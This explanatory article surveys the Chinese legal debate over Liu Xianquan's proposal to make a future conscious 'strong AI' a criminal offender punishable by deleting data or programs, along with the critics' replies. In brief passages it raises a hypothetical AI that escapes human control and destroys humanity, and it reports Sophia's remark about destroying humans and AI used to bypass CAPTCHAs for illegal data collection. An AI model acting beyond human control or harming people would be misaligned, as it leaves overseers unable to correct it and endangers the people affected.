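# Liu Xianquan and the Chinese debate over whether AI can be a subject of crime

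## What did Liu Xianquan propose about AI and criminal liability?

Liu Xianquan (刘宪权) is a professor of criminal law at East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai. Since 2018 he has argued that if an AI system one day acts of its own will and does serious harm, Chinese law should treat the system itself as the offender and punish it. He acknowledged that no such system existed at the time. The proposal divided Chinese criminal lawyers into an affirmative camp (肯定说), which accepts such a system as a possible offender, and a negative camp (否定说), which rejects it.

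Liu took his doctorate at Erasmus University in the Netherlands and made his name in economic crime before turning to AI. The Japanese criminal lawyer Matsumiya Takaaki ranks him first among researchers in China in that field. Liu still works on economic crime, and in *人工智能时代滥用技术优势交易行为的刑法规制* (2026) he examines when traders who exploit superior technology commit the crime of market manipulation.

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set out three steps towards a world-leading position by 2030, as the news site Huanqiu (环球网) reported. The plan also listed laws and ethical norms among its "safeguard measures", which Hou Naizhen (2022), in *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について*, a survey of Chinese AI ethics, takes as the start of a boom in that subject. Liu Renwen, in *知的エージェントをめぐる刑事上のリスク及びその責任帰属*, a paper on the criminal risks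 of intelligent agents, describes explosive growth in criminal lawyers' writing on AI after the plan. Even Liu Yanhong (2019), in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判*, a hostile review of the whole literature, agreed that legal research on AI was flourishing as never before. According to Ye Liangfang (2019), in *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？*, criminal lawyers differed from other disciplines in concentrating on the single question of whether AI could be a criminal subject.

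### Guilt in Chinese criminal law

A criminal subject (刑事责任主体) is someone or something that the law can hold guilty of a crime and punish. Chinese law has two kinds, natural persons and "units" (单位), which are companies or other organisations. The Criminal Law of 1979 did not include units, but the 1997 revision added them. For a unit crime (单位犯罪), courts generally fine the organisation and punish the people responsible within it.

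For a natural person, guilt requires both discernment (辨认能力), the ability to understand one's act and its consequences, and control (控制能力), the ability to choose whether to do it. Someone who lacks either at the time of the act because of mental illness bears no criminal responsibility.

The offender must also have acted with intent or negligence. People act with intent when they know that their conduct will cause harm and either want the harm or accept it. They are negligent when they should have foreseen the harm but did not, or when they foresaw it but carelessly trusted that it would not happen. Negligence is a crime only where a statute makes it one. Harm caused without intent or negligence is an accident, and nobody goes to prison for it, even if the harm is serious.

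### Yesterday, today and tomorrow

Liu Xianquan published two articles on the subject at the start of 2018, one with Hu Hejia (胡荷佳) in the journal 法学. He gave a fuller account in the same journal a year later, and that article appeared in Japanese as *人工知能時代における刑事責任の変遷* (2021) ("Changes in criminal liability in the age of AI"). The article divides the history of robots into yesterday, today and tomorrow. Liu uses "robots" to mean software as well as machines with bodies.

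Yesterday's machines are ordinary robots, which carry out a program and cannot learn. Today's are weak AI, which uses deep learning (layered networks that find patterns in large amounts of data) but acts only within limits set by its designers and users. Tomorrow's would be strong AI, which would decide and act under its own consciousness and will, outside its designed program. As a robot's discernment and control grow, human will plays a smaller part in its conduct. Liu treats free decision as the core of criminal capacity, so he argues that criminal liability must shift when the decision-maker changes.

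Liu Xianquan's model of an ordinary robot is the cash machine. Chinese scholars had long disputed whether a thief who empties one commits fraud by deceiving it or simply commits theft. Some treated it as a mere machine and others as a stand-in for the bank clerk. Liu takes a middle position. He argues that programmers gave the cash machine one function of a human brain, recognising a card and password, so a person who uses someone else's card exploits that function and commits fraud. A person who exploits a mechanical fault commits theft. He therefore considers Xu Ting guilty of theft for drawing more than 170,000 yuan from a faulty machine in 2006, when his account held about 170 yuan. If someone uses an ordinary robot as the tool of a crime, only the user is liable, just as the maker of a kitchen knife is not liable for a stabbing.

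Liu Xianquan puts figures on this progression. The "human" element makes up 10–30% of an ordinary robot, perhaps 50–70% of weak AI, and over 90% of strong AI. He uses "human" to mean how closely the machine's abilities resemble a person's, so the figure rises as actual human control falls. He offers no way of measuring it. The nearest thing to evidence is a footnote about a 2017 contest in which an image-reading system was slightly better than doctors from top-grade hospitals at recognising rectal cancer on scans, and much faster. He even allows a figure above 100% for strong AI, which is impossible if the figures are shares of a whole. The percentages are best read as an illustration of the argument, but he does draw a conclusion about liability from the figure for weak AI. Because weak AI contains more of the human element, he argues, its developers and users should bear heavier liability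 than people who commit crimes with ordinary robots.

### Who answers for weak AI

Weak AI is a tool in this scheme, and it can never be guilty. Liu Xianquan thinks that existing offences already cover most of its misuse, among them theft of personal data, insider trading and market manipulation. He does find some loose ends. If somebody opened a brothel staffed by robots in China, a court that convicted the owner of organising prostitution might be stretching the offence by analogy, which the principle of legality forbids. His main concern, though, is how to divide liability between the people who develop a system and the people who use it. If they plan a crime together, the ordinary rules on joint crime apply. If they do not, he distinguishes these cases:

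| What happened | Developer | User |
|---|---|---|
| The developer built the robot solely for crime, and the user knew it | Intentional crime | Intentional crime |
| The developer built the robot solely for crime, but the user thought it lawful | Intentional crime | Negligent crime if the user had a duty to foresee the harm; otherwise an accident |
| The robot had a lawful purpose and the user misused it | No liability | Intentional or negligent crime, depending on the user's state of mind |
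| Careless design left a flaw, and the user knowingly exploited it | Negligent crime | Intentional crime, possibly as one who commits it through another |
| Careless design left a flaw, and the user was careless too | Negligent crime | Negligent crime |
| The harm came from the limits of the technology or causes that were hard to foresee | Accident | Accident |

The rules here are the ordinary ones on intent and negligence, applied to designers and users. Liu Xianquan also wants legislators to write down the duties on which negligence depends. He argues that designers should have a high professional duty of care, since the technology is risky and few outsiders understand it. Users should have a professional duty only in special fields such as medicine or aerospace, and otherwise no more than the care expected in daily life. He thinks legislation on AI should mainly encourage and guide the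 technology, with prohibition secondary.

Liu Xianquan applies this scheme to self-driving cars. Suppose that a fully automated car breaks a traffic rule and kills someone. The traditional offence of causing a traffic accident applies to a person engaged in transport, but this car carries only passengers. If they did not interfere with the driving, they contributed nothing to the crash and bear no liability. Because the car was following its program, Liu attributes the violation to the program's designer. If a statute requires designers to make sure that their cars obey the traffic rules, the designer is guilty of a negligent crime. He considers this beyond doubt, and takes the same view when the program malfunctions, because he attributes malfunctions to error or carelessness in the design.

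That last step is too quick, because negligence requires the designer to have breached a duty of care, not just to have made an error that caused the crash. A learning system can go wrong in a way that a careful designer could not have foreseen. Such a crash belongs in the last row of the table, where nobody is liable. Liu Xianquan does not say how a court should distinguish it from a crash caused by negligence. He also leaves legislators to deal with the harder case of his own day, in which a partly automated car asks its driver to take over shortly before a collision.

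The last row shows what writers on this subject call a responsibility gap, where no human caused the harm intentionally or negligently, so nobody can be convicted. Liu Xianquan accepts this gap for weak AI, calling the harm an accident, but not for strong AI.

### The strong AI thesis

Liu had already set out the test for strong AI in the 2018 article with Hu Hejia, which Ye Liangfang quotes. Under this test, a robot should bear criminal responsibility if it has developed its own consciousness and will through deep learning and then, acting outside its program, commits a seriously harmful act that meets the legal definition of a crime. A robot that causes serious harm while acting within its program is still a tool, and its makers or users are responsible for the harm. A robot that acts outside its program because of a fault, without any will of its own, is a defective tool.

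Liu Xianquan thinks it is wrong to punish the humans behind a strong AI as if the machine were their instrument, because by definition they did not decide what it did. Liu Renwen rejects Liu Xianquan's thesis but concedes that convicting developers who met every reasonable standard, for conduct they could not specifically foresee, would violate the principle that people answer only for their own blameworthy acts.

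Liu Xianquan gives three grounds for making strong AI a criminal subject. The first and most important is that it would have discernment and control. It would perceive the facts through "electronic eyes" and "electronic ears" and judge the nature and consequences of its conduct by the ethical and legal norms in its program. Its processing speed would let it control its conduct precisely, and it would decide for itself whether to act. The second ground is that a strong AI, as a single individual with a will, would resemble a natural person more closely than a company does, and the law already punishes companies. The third is that lawmakers abroad had begun to consider a legal status for robots.

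The argument depends mostly on the first ground, which contains a tension. The machine is supposed to know right from wrong through norms that humans wrote into its program, yet it becomes liable only by acting outside that program. These ideas can be compatible, just as people can break rules they learned from their parents, but liability then depends on the machine's ability to adopt a norm and reject it, which the article barely discusses. The article also describes no procedure by which a court could distinguish a robot that willed the harm from one that malfunctioned, which would look alike from the outside because both did something nobody programmed.

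Under Liu's proposal, if a human and a strong AI commit a crime together, both are liable under the ordinary rules on joint crime. A developer who took part therefore cannot escape liability by pointing to the machine's free will.

Punishment needs more invention. China's main penalties run from supervision in the community through imprisonment to death, and its supplementary ones are fines, confiscation of property and loss of political rights. Liu Xianquan admits that none of them fits a robot as the law stands, and proposes a new set, graded by how much harm the robot did. For strong AI without a body there are three:

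- Deleting data removes the information that the system needs to commit the crime. He compares this to cutting off a murderer's hands.
- Modifying the program limits the system's ability to learn and to acquire data, until it loses independent discernment and control and can act only within limits that humans set. In his own terms, this turns a strong AI back into a weak one.
- Deleting the program ends the system's existence, and he likens it to the death penalty.

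For robots with bodies, Liu borrows more directly from the penalties for people. A court could restrict a robot's movements or confine it while technicians reloaded ethical and legal norms into it as a form of re-education. If that failed, the state would destroy the robot. Courts could also impose fines and confiscation if the law ever let AI hold property, and could remove political rights if the law ever granted them to AI. He thinks even the existing human penalties might apply if engineers one day build robots with humanlike feelings and a sense of touch. Whether deleting data from a machine counts as punishment became one of the main points of dispute.

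All of this is a proposal for future legislation. Liu Xianquan firmly agrees with his critics that the AI of his day has no independent consciousness or will, remains a human tool, and cannot be guilty of anything. He applies this even to Norman, a system that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained in 2018 on images and text about death and presented as the world's first "psychopathic" AI. He points out that Norman's grim descriptions of the world still depended on the data and the program that the researchers had given it. Ye Liangfang, who argues that strong AI is impossible, confirms that the two camps agree about weak AI.

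The thesis soon had followers, and some went further. In *被害者視角*, a study of robots as victims of crime, Jia Jian (2021) drew on a book Liu Xianquan edited in 2018 and argued that anyone who accepts that robots can be offenders has no ground for denying that they can also be victims. Liu Xianquan has kept to his three stages. In *人工智能时代公民隐私权的刑法保护* (2025), an article on privacy, he discusses generative AI, which produces text and images, under the heading of weak AI.

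## Can an AI system be blamed and punished?

Some of Liu Xianquan's critics deny that a machine could ever have a mind. Others say that a mind would not be enough for guilt, or that nothing done to a machine could count as punishing it. He answered some of these objections in his 2019 article in the journal 法学, and others the same year in 法学评论, in a reply to those who deny that AI can be a subject of crime.

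### Could a machine have a mind?

Of the critics, Ye Liangfang goes furthest, holding that no AI system can ever be a criminal subject because strong AI is impossible. Ye's argument covers cognition, consciousness and emotion. Ye complains that other critics either assert their view without argument or merely point out that current AI is primitive, and so concede that a more advanced system might be guilty.

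Ye wrote in 2019 that AI did well only in single fields that humans had defined for it. The chess computer Deep Blue won by searching through possible moves, and the Go program AlphaGo won with records of human games and fast calculation. Ye compared these victories to a word contest in which one player relies on memory while the other has a team looking things up in a dictionary. Ye also argued that machines lacked common sense. A three-year-old knows that moving a toy block does not change its colour or shape, but Ye thought programmers would have to write down every such fact and would eventually face too many combinations to cover. Ye allowed that general AI might be possible in theory, though perhaps harder than crossing Everest, but saw no way to build machines that discover new knowledge.

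Later AI systems are general enough that narrowness is no longer a good reason to rule out criminal capacity. A single model can now hold a conversation, write software, interpret images and prove theorems that no mathematician had proved. These models learned common-sense facts in training, without anyone having to list them, though they still make some mistakes that a child would not.

Ye argues that a machine without consciousness has no free will, and that AI has no capacity for control. Ye thinks engineers could not make a machine conscious by copying a human brain in hardware, because the brain is too complex and too poorly understood. Giving a machine a child's curiosity would also fail, in Ye's view, because machine learning is only brute calculation, and so would connecting it to a living brain, because people can send commands to machines but not consciousness. Even if scientists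 discovered how the brain produces consciousness, Ye says, they could not transfer it to a machine, because a machine is made of silicon and does not grow up among people.

Nobody knows what produces consciousness, so Ye has no basis for being certain that silicon cannot. Ye also argues that a self-driving car has no will because it does not move until a human starts it, and that people will always be able to make machines do as they wish. That shows dependence, but something dependent can still have a will, as a prisoner does who cannot leave a cell until a guard opens the door.

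Zhen Hang's *人工智能刑法"主体性"否定* (2024), which draws on cognitive science, relies instead on the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for matching symbols. The answers satisfy the Chinese speakers outside, although the person understands none of them. Zhen argues that an AI system likewise recognises objects without grasping the social meaning of its conduct, and that its apparent self-control is only the execution of an algorithm, so humans remain in control. Liu Xianquan credits Searle with the term "strong AI", but Searle used it for a view he rejected. Philosophers still dispute the Chinese room, and a common reply is that the understanding belongs to the whole system of person, rulebook and room.

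Liu Xianquan responds that gradual improvements in quantity eventually produce a change in quality, which may come suddenly. He offers no theory of consciousness to support this expectation, and better performance alone does not prove it. However, his proposal applies only if strong AI is developed. If Ye is right that strong AI is impossible, the rule would never apply, so it would be useless but not unjust.

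### Would discernment and control be enough?

Liu Renwen argues that even if a learning machine has discernment and control, it cannot be an offender, because these capacities are necessary but not sufficient. He quotes the criminal lawyer Pi Yong, who observes that farm and wild animals have them too. The law must therefore require a capacity tied to the norms of human society.

Liu Renwen argues that the affirmative camp wrongly equates "autonomous consciousness and will" with discernment and control. A person deciding whether to steal a wallet not only notices that it is within reach but also understands that taking it is wrong and can refuse for that reason. Criminal law condemns offenders in order to uphold its norms and direct people to obey them. This works only on someone who understands what a norm is.

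Feng Jie's *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思* (2019), a study of AI's status in law generally, develops this distinction with the example of a chimpanzee. The chimpanzee learns that taking a banana from its keeper earns a pat and that taking one from another chimpanzee earns a blow, so it changes its behaviour. It knows what it can do without being hit, but it has no idea of what it ought to do. For people, rules also give actions their meaning. The same movement of the hand in signing a name can marry two people, transfer property or vouch for the truth of a statement.

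Feng Jie classes robots with chimpanzees. She accepts that they have self-awareness, choice and the ability to correct themselves, but says that they find only regularities. A system that has studied a huge number of judgments can predict which facts lead to which result, but it does not understand why courts should treat like cases alike.

Liu Xianquan partly answers Liu Renwen's objection. He points out that humans are not born with morality either and learn it through education, so he thinks engineers can teach it to robots by writing ethical norms into their programs. But a robot could store a norm without understanding it. The objection still holds against the test in Liu Xianquan's 2018 article with Hu Hejia, which requires only that the robot formed its own will and caused serious harm while acting outside its program. A machine could meet that test without understanding the law it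 broke.

The objection does not show that no machine could ever have such a grasp, and the technology has advanced here too. Language models can explain a legal rule's purpose, apply the rule to a new case and explain why an exception would be unfair. Feng Jie's description of a machine that registers only permission and punishment does not fit that behaviour well. A defender of the Chinese room argument would answer that the models handle words about norms without understanding them. Courts also rely on outward evidence to judge a human defendant's discernment. A court faced with a machine would have to decide whether the same kind of evidence was enough, and neither camp offers a test for this.

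Liu Renwen also claims more bluntly that, in criminal law theory, only humans can ultimately be responsible. This is circular as an argument against Liu Xianquan, because it assumes the point in dispute. Anyone who makes this claim must also explain why China punishes companies.

### Are companies a precedent?

Liu Xianquan relies heavily on the example of companies in his reply in 法学评论. In a passage that Liu Renwen quotes, Liu Xianquan says that the biggest difference between a human and an intelligent robot is that the human is alive. He argues that life cannot be a requirement for being a criminal subject, because units, such as companies, can be criminal subjects even though they are not alive.

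Liu Xianquan also claims in his 法学 article that strong AI would be more like a person than a company is. He reasons that a unit, such as a company, exists only through its members and that its only will is their collective will.

Critics reply that Liu Xianquan has misunderstood why the law can punish a company. Liu Yanhong points out that a unit's will is a human will, as when its leaders make a decision together, and that a unit cannot form one without them. Feng Jie explains that when certain people act in the way a company's charter lays down, the law attributes their acts to the company, much as it attributes an agent's acts to the person the agent represents. People build robots, but they do not make up a robot or make its decisions as they do for a company. If the law connected a robot's conduct to humans at all, it would attribute that conduct to them, whereas with a company it attributes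 human conduct to the company.

Ye Liangfang adds that punishing a company also works through people. The fine falls on the shareholders, who then have a reason to improve the company's management and its compliance with the law. Human motives help produce corporate crime, and punishment can influence those motives, but in the case Liu Xianquan has in mind, no human chose the crime.

Liu Renwen has two further objections. The first is that a company keeps the proceeds of its crimes, whereas an AI system has no rights and cannot own anything. The second is that civil and administrative law already recognised companies when criminal law began to punish them. They do not recognise AI in this way, so criminal law would be recognising it before they do, which he considers the wrong order.

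To support his view, Liu Xianquan cites a 2016 European Parliament report that proposed the status of "electronic persons" for the most complex autonomous robots, and Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to the robot Sophia. He admits that none of these machines is close to strong AI. The passage he quotes from the European report is about paying for damage and making transactions, so it gives little support to the idea that a robot can be criminally guilty. Liu Renwen says that critics, including AI scientists, regard such grants of status as publicity stunts.

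Legislators could give AI systems the civil standing they lack. Shi Guanbin (2019), in *人工智能民事主体资格论*, a study of AI in civil law, finds no obstacle in principle to doing so. Shi suggests that compulsory insurance money could serve the same purpose as a company's registered capital, giving the system assets from which to pay damages. But Shi sees no urgency while existing law is adequate, and thinks the choice should depend on what serves human interests. On this view, Liu Renwen's point about civil law is a reason to delay recognising AI offenders until civil law recognises AI, but it does not rule them out permanently.

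The comparison with companies rebuts the objection that an offender must be alive, but it does not show that a machine can be guilty. The law holds companies responsible through the people in them, whereas Liu Xianquan defines strong AI as acting without human decisions. The more closely a machine resembles a person, the less the comparison supports his case, and the more he has to rely on the machine's capacity for discernment and control.

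### Is deleting a program a punishment?

One early objection was that a robot cannot be an offender because none of China's existing penalties fits it. Liu Xianquan replies that legislators first decide what is a crime and then design the penalties. He gives the example of organisations, which Chinese law calls "units". The 1979 law did not treat them as offenders, partly because its main penalties, such as imprisonment, could not apply to them. As crime by organisations grew, legislators found a way to punish them in 1997, and he thinks they can do the same for strong AI.

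This is a good answer to the complaint that the present list of penalties is too short. But the 1997 precedent is weaker than Liu Xianquan suggests. Fines were already on the list, and everyone agreed that they were punishments, so legislators only had to extend them to a new kind of offender. Liu must first show that deletion is a punishment.

Liu Yanhong denies that deleting or altering a robot's program is punishment. Service centres for electronic products routinely delete, replace and correct programs, or scrap a device at its owner's request, without a criminal conviction. This work is justified because it fixes the problem, whereas punishment condemns the offender and causes suffering. Humans feel the pain of prison by nature, but a robot could feel only the pain its designers gave it, and Liu Yanhong ranks it below an ant, which at least has a sense of touch. She adds that criminal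 law is a last resort, and that technical rules for developers and users could achieve the same results. Zhou Mingchuan, another critic whom Liu Renwen cites, regards deletion as a restriction on the owner's property.

The fact that technicians delete data every day is weak evidence that deletion can't be a punishment. People also hand over money every day, but a fine is still a punishment because a court imposes it as a judgment on what someone did. A court could pass the same kind of judgment on a machine. It is harder to say whether the machine would suffer or understand anything as a result.

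Ye Liangfang thinks that punishment would not deter an AI system, because it has no real emotions. Ye draws on the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasure and pain govern human conduct, and on the German jurist Feuerbach, who held that the law deters people by threatening a harm greater than the frustration of an unsatisfied desire. Such threats cannot deter a machine that neither enjoys crime nor fears deletion. Some engineers try to make computers recognise and express emotions, but Ye regards the results as imitation produced by calculation.

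Some supporters of AI liability say that feelings do not matter, because legislators can make anything a subject if they see a need. They point to the animal trials of medieval Europe. In 1522 a church court at Autun in France tried a group of rats for eating the barley crop, and their lawyer defended them successfully. Historians have counted more than 200 such trials between the ninth and nineteenth centuries. This history shows that a legislature can allow a non-human to be tried, but it gives no reason for doing so. Ye replies that the trials now look like farce, since an animal cannot connect the trial with its misdeed and other animals learn nothing from it.

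Liu Renwen asks whether erasing a robot's "criminal memory" would guarantee that it never offended again, and why, if changing its program works, the designers did not do so at the start. Liu Renwen also asks whether humans would be able to destroy a strong AI if it can escape their control and even destroy humanity, as its supporters fear. Liu Xianquan could answer the design question by saying that a strong AI by definition does things its program did not provide for, and that its makers may learn what to change only after the harm. But engineers call it a repair when they find and correct a fault after an accident, so this answer brings him closer to Liu Yanhong's view.

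Liu Xianquan thinks engineers may one day build robots with feelings. If such a robot valued its own existence, deletion would take away something that mattered to it, and the comparison with a service centre would fail. The dispute over punishment therefore depends on the unresolved dispute over consciousness and emotion. Liu Yanhong is right that deleting a machine without feelings only removes a danger, and the state can do that through security measures (保安处分), which involve no blame.

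Zhen Hang has a different worry, that deletion, modification and destruction are so foreign to punishment that writing them into the criminal law might lead to their use on humans. China already has the death penalty, and it is hard to see what "modifying the program" of a person would mean as a criminal sentence. But Zhen does identify a problem with Liu Xianquan's comparison to cutting off a murderer's hands, a punishment that modern Chinese law does not allow.

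### Does the law need rebuilding?

Liu Xianquan concludes that China should reconstruct its system of penalties so that it can punish strong AI. Ji Yang (冀洋) and several other critics conclude that the system of criminal responsibility does not need reconstruction.

Feng Wenjie and Li Yongsheng (2020) defend the negative camp on philosophical grounds in *AI刑事责任主体否定论的法理与哲理证成*. They argue that AI will not fundamentally change the principles by which criminal law assigns responsibility, and they regard even strong AI as an electrically powered machine that humans can control. Like Ye, they criticise their own side for ignoring the future machines that the affirmative camp has in mind. But the strong AI that Liu Xianquan describes does not stay under human control, so they too exclude the hard case by definition. They would manage the risks through algorithm design and legal supervision at every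 stage of development.

Yu Chong's *刑事合规视野下人工智能的刑法评价进路*, a study of corporate compliance and AI, makes this approach more concrete. Yu says that criminal law should judge what developers do, not the machine's supposed "acts". If companies have to make their algorithms explainable and their data transparent, investigators can look for the human fault behind a harmful decision, such as careless design or defective data. These requirements would also give companies a reason to control their systems before harm occurs, and they do not require a new kind of offender. Zhou Guangquan's *人工智能时代的过失犯论* (2026) likewise adapts the law of negligence to AI, by asking whether designers and manufacturers built in reasonable safeguards against its risks.

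This is persuasive for weak AI, and Liu Xianquan's own scheme for developers and users works similarly. However, a law based only on human fault leaves the responsibility gap open. Some critics may find that acceptable, since the law already treats many other disasters as accidents, but Liu Renwen does not. Although he rejects the idea that AI can be an offender, he writes that existing legal dogmatics (法教义学), the scholarship that works from the current system of rules, can deal with machines of limited autonomy but has difficulty with a conscious AI that goes beyond its design. He therefore wants scholars to develop new doctrine and help legislators write new rules. So one can agree with Liu Xianquan that the law has a gap while rejecting his way of filling it.

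Wu Yisen (2025), in *人工智能犯罪归责的行为主体论路径*, takes a position between the two camps. Wu argues that Liu Xianquan's side cannot say when an AI system becomes a criminal subject, and that the other side, by calling AI a tool, fails to account for its autonomy. Wu instead separates the ability to act from the ability to bear guilt. An AI system with autonomous awareness, whose conduct has the same social significance as a human act, could count as an actor in criminal law without being a responsible offender. Courts could then treat it as a participant when applying existing doctrines to the humans involved, such as the rules on participants who exceed the agreed plan or supervisors who negligently fail to prevent a crime. But Wu's test also depends on autonomous awareness, so a court would still have to determine whether the AI system had it.

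## Is AI's criminal liability a real question for legal scholars yet?

Most of Liu Xianquan's critics accepted that he was asking a real question and disputed his answer, but Liu Yanhong, then a professor at Southeast University, disputed the question itself. In her 2019 review in the journal 东方法学, she accuses Chinese research on law and AI of 反智化, literally "anti-intellectualisation". She means that normally rational lawyers had abandoned the common sense any intelligent person should keep, and were writing about machines that either did not exist or were not AI. She thinks there is little to study either way, because weak AI poses few problems for existing law, and anyone who writes about strong AI is no longer writing about the present era and has skipped a series of unsettled questions.

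She accuses lawyers of relabeling ordinary automation as AI, replacing real problems with false ones, and offering policy proposals when they should be doing legal dogmatics. She also suspects that some of them are chasing citations.

Her criticism went far beyond criminal law. The civil lawyer Wang Liming (2018), in *人工智能时代对民法学的新挑战*, had cited Stephen Hawking and the film *The Terminator*, and denied that it was alarmist to say thinking robots might end human civilisation. Early in 2019 the editors of a law-journal symposium on AI listed the possible mistreatment of highly intelligent robots among the concerns that prompted it.

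Liu Yanhong does not name Liu Xianquan in her text or footnotes, but several passages closely match his work, though others do not match it at all. She mocks the attitude of 宁可信其有, "better to believe that it exists", and the advice to make repairs before it rains, both of which Liu Xianquan's 2019 article recommends. She puts "tomorrow", his name for the age of strong AI, in quotation marks when she asks how near strong AI is. The penalties she rejects are the ones he proposed.

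### Automation under a new name

Liu Yanhong's test for AI is whether a machine is autonomous, making its own choices, or automatic, repeating a process. She adds the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy's five marks of an intelligent entity: it communicates, knows itself, knows the outside world, pursues goals and is creative.

In 2015 a robot at a Volkswagen factory in Germany killed a technician by seizing them and pressing them against a metal plate. Chinese lawyers discussed the death as the first killing by a robot. Liu Yanhong answers that the machine could not think and was only running an automatic routine. She considers the death an ordinary industrial accident and argues that if it belongs to AI law, injuries from tractors do too.

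Her point about the machine is sound, but she gives poor evidence that lawyers drew the wrong lesson from the accident. She cites a 2014 article on the security of the Internet of Things for the view that such a killing shows AI should bear legal responsibility, but that article came out a year before the accident. A better example appeared after her critique, when Liu Renwen listed the Volkswagen death among accidents that "smart robots" had caused through program faults.

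Her other example is the cash machine. Some scholars had classed withdrawals with a lost or stolen card as property crime against AI. She points out that China's first cash machine went into service in 1987, and that the old dispute over whether such a machine can be deceived had nothing to do with AI. She adds that if cash machines, mobile banking and the payment service Alipay all count as AI, China already leads the world in adopting it.

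None of this undermines Liu Xianquan's thesis, since he too puts the cash machine in the stage before AI. He also puts factory robot arms there, which would presumably include the Volkswagen machine. Some of his examples of weak AI are easier to challenge. He writes that in Britain's first robotic heart-valve repair, the robot mistook the position of the heart and pierced the aorta, and the patient died a week later. His footnote identifies the machine as a Da Vinci, which a surgeon steers from a console and which makes no decisions itself. The fatal Uber and Tesla crashes of 2018, which he also cites, are better examples because software was driving the cars.

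### False problems

Liu Yanhong's main example of a false problem is the robot Sophia, which became a Saudi citizen in October 2017. The robot had told its designer, "I want to destroy humans". Liu Yanhong complains that lawyers treated Sophia's citizenship as proof that the law had to recognise robots as persons. Some commentators asked whether dismantling Sophia would be murder. She quotes the view that Sophia is to AI what a conjuror is to real magic, and a remark by the AI investor Kai-Fu Lee that granting the robot citizenship was an insult to humanity. She adds that Saudi women could not yet legally drive on their own, so it was hard to say what rights a "female" robot had gained.

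This criticism does apply to Liu Xianquan's use of Sophia as a precedent. His other precedent, the European Parliament's proposal, is more serious, but it treats "electronic persons" only as a long-term possibility. His argument from discernment and control doesn't depend on either precedent.

Liu Yanhong also thinks lawyers make too much of AI in the courts. She thinks replacing a clerk's typing with speech recognition matters no more than the clerk's earlier move from handwriting to a keyboard. She wants scholars to ask first why courts should use programs that help judges with sentencing, since developers can build their own biases and commercial interests into the algorithms. Zuo Weimin partly confirms her view in *热与冷* ("Hot and cold"), finding that Chinese officials and academics gave legal AI more attention than their counterparts in many other countries, but that it had little success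 in practice.

She also counted copyright in AI-generated content as a false problem. She argued that copyright protects original intellectual creation, whereas a program that writes a poem only combines stored words and understands nothing of love or loneliness. In her view, the poem is therefore not a "work", and there is no need to ask how to protect it.

Chinese courts have already had to consider who owns AI-generated works. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court heard a man's claim that a blogger had used, without permission, a picture he had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The court held that the picture was a work, because his choice of prompts and settings showed intellectual input, and that he was its author. *涉人工智能案件的审判难点及应对思路*, a study of 220 Chinese court decisions involving AI, lists the ownership of AI works among the difficulties judges face. It suggests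 protecting them for the time being as virtual property and distinguishing them from human works on display. Zhang Yaoming (2025), in *AI 與學術期刊*, still describes ownership as disputed and as a challenge to existing law.

So the problem was real, and Liu Yanhong was wrong to dismiss it. Her description of machine poetry also suits the programs of 2019 better than today's language models. But her second claim, that the law should not recognise the machine as an author, is consistent with the Beijing court's decision. The Chinese speech-technology company iFlytek similarly argued in comments to the World Intellectual Property Organization that AI works carry copyright and that the author is the person operating the system. Judges still had to decide how much a person must contribute to count as the author. A new technology can thus raise a real legal question even if the machine never becomes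 a legal subject, and the same may be true in criminal law.

### Proposals in place of doctrine

Liu Yanhong distinguishes research that solves individual problems from research that develops a system of principles and rules. She says law needs both, but writers on AI were producing only the first kind. She compares legal dogmatics to a set of formulas that lawyers can reuse and that keep the parts of the law compatible. Making AI a legal person to solve one problem, she argues, upsets the rest of the system. She asks whether an AI system that held copyright could sue someone who left its name off a work, whether its developers would need its consent to change its program, and whether anyone could still own it. If it caused damage, compensation would come from an insurance policy or a fund that people had paid for. She similarly objects to the proposed penalties, arguing that deletion is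 not punishment.

Liu Xianquan leaves such questions to future legislators. These questions show how large the reform would be, but not that it is impossible, since legislators once had to settle similar matters for companies.

Liu Yanhong thinks AI has left the basic doctrines of law intact, and that the remaining work is to apply them to new situations, for example by asking how technology changes people's own duty of care. In a later article, *AI 换脸行为刑法规制的纠偏*, Liu Yanhong and Jiang Wenzhi (2024) describe the use of AI to put someone's face into pornography or to impersonate them as a criminal-law problem of practical significance. They would address it by applying the existing offences properly, counting the harm to the individual victim as well as to society and punishing separate acts separately. They see no need for new legislation, and the offender in their analysis is always a human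 being.

Zhou Guangquan also focuses on human fault, arguing that AI cannot be used without people. But Zhou holds that solving problems matters more than thinking in systems, which is nearly the reverse of Liu Yanhong's complaint. Zhou also adjusts the doctrine of negligence so that a designer need only have foreseen a low and fairly indefinite danger, not the specific harm. Even a law that punishes only humans may therefore have to change its existing rules.

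### Liu Renwen's defence of the question

Liu Renwen answers Liu Yanhong by name. He accepts that her criticism gives the more radical writers a reason to reflect, but thinks she has gone from one extreme to the other. He insists that the criminal risks of AI are a "real question", and lists cases as evidence. Besides the Volkswagen death and the Uber crash, he cites a fatal Tesla accident in 2016, when the car's software mistook the bright side of a lorry's trailer for the sky. He also cites a Chinese platform that in 2015 used AI to defeat the image tests websites use to block bots, and so obtained personal information illegally.

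He also rejects her argument that criminal law should be a last resort. He says that principle restrains the state's power to punish, but does not mean that the smallest possible criminal law is always best. In his view, legislators may extend the law where a danger exists and other measures cannot deal with it. He defends policy proposals too, because he thinks they can start the new doctrine he wants.

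Liu Renwen is right that AI can already cause serious harm, but Liu Yanhong does not deny it. She says that every machine carries risk and that lawyers should study the human duty of care. Liu Renwen's cases all involve ordinary machines or weak AI, so they cannot show that scholars need to study the guilt of strong AI. His argument for studying it depends on possible future danger, and he quotes another scholar's warning that humanity could be destroyed if it mishandles strong AI.

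He proposes that the state apply security measures to the machine as a dangerous thing, without deciding whether it is guilty. If there were evidence that an autonomous system had seriously harmed people and would go on doing so, the judicial authorities would consult technical experts and then order measures to remove the danger. They would not have to prove that the system had a will or understood the law. Engineers might end up deleting or changing the same program as under Liu Xianquan's scheme, but no court would convict the machine, and the responsibility gap would remain.

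### Preparing before the machine exists

Liu Xianquan reportedly answered the critique in early 2020 in the journal 法学, in an article on "pseudo-criticism" (伪批判). In a 2019 article, he had already argued for starting work on the question early, replying to scholars such as Huang Yunbo, who had dismissed forecasts about AI as guesswork and compared the experts to blind men describing an elephant.

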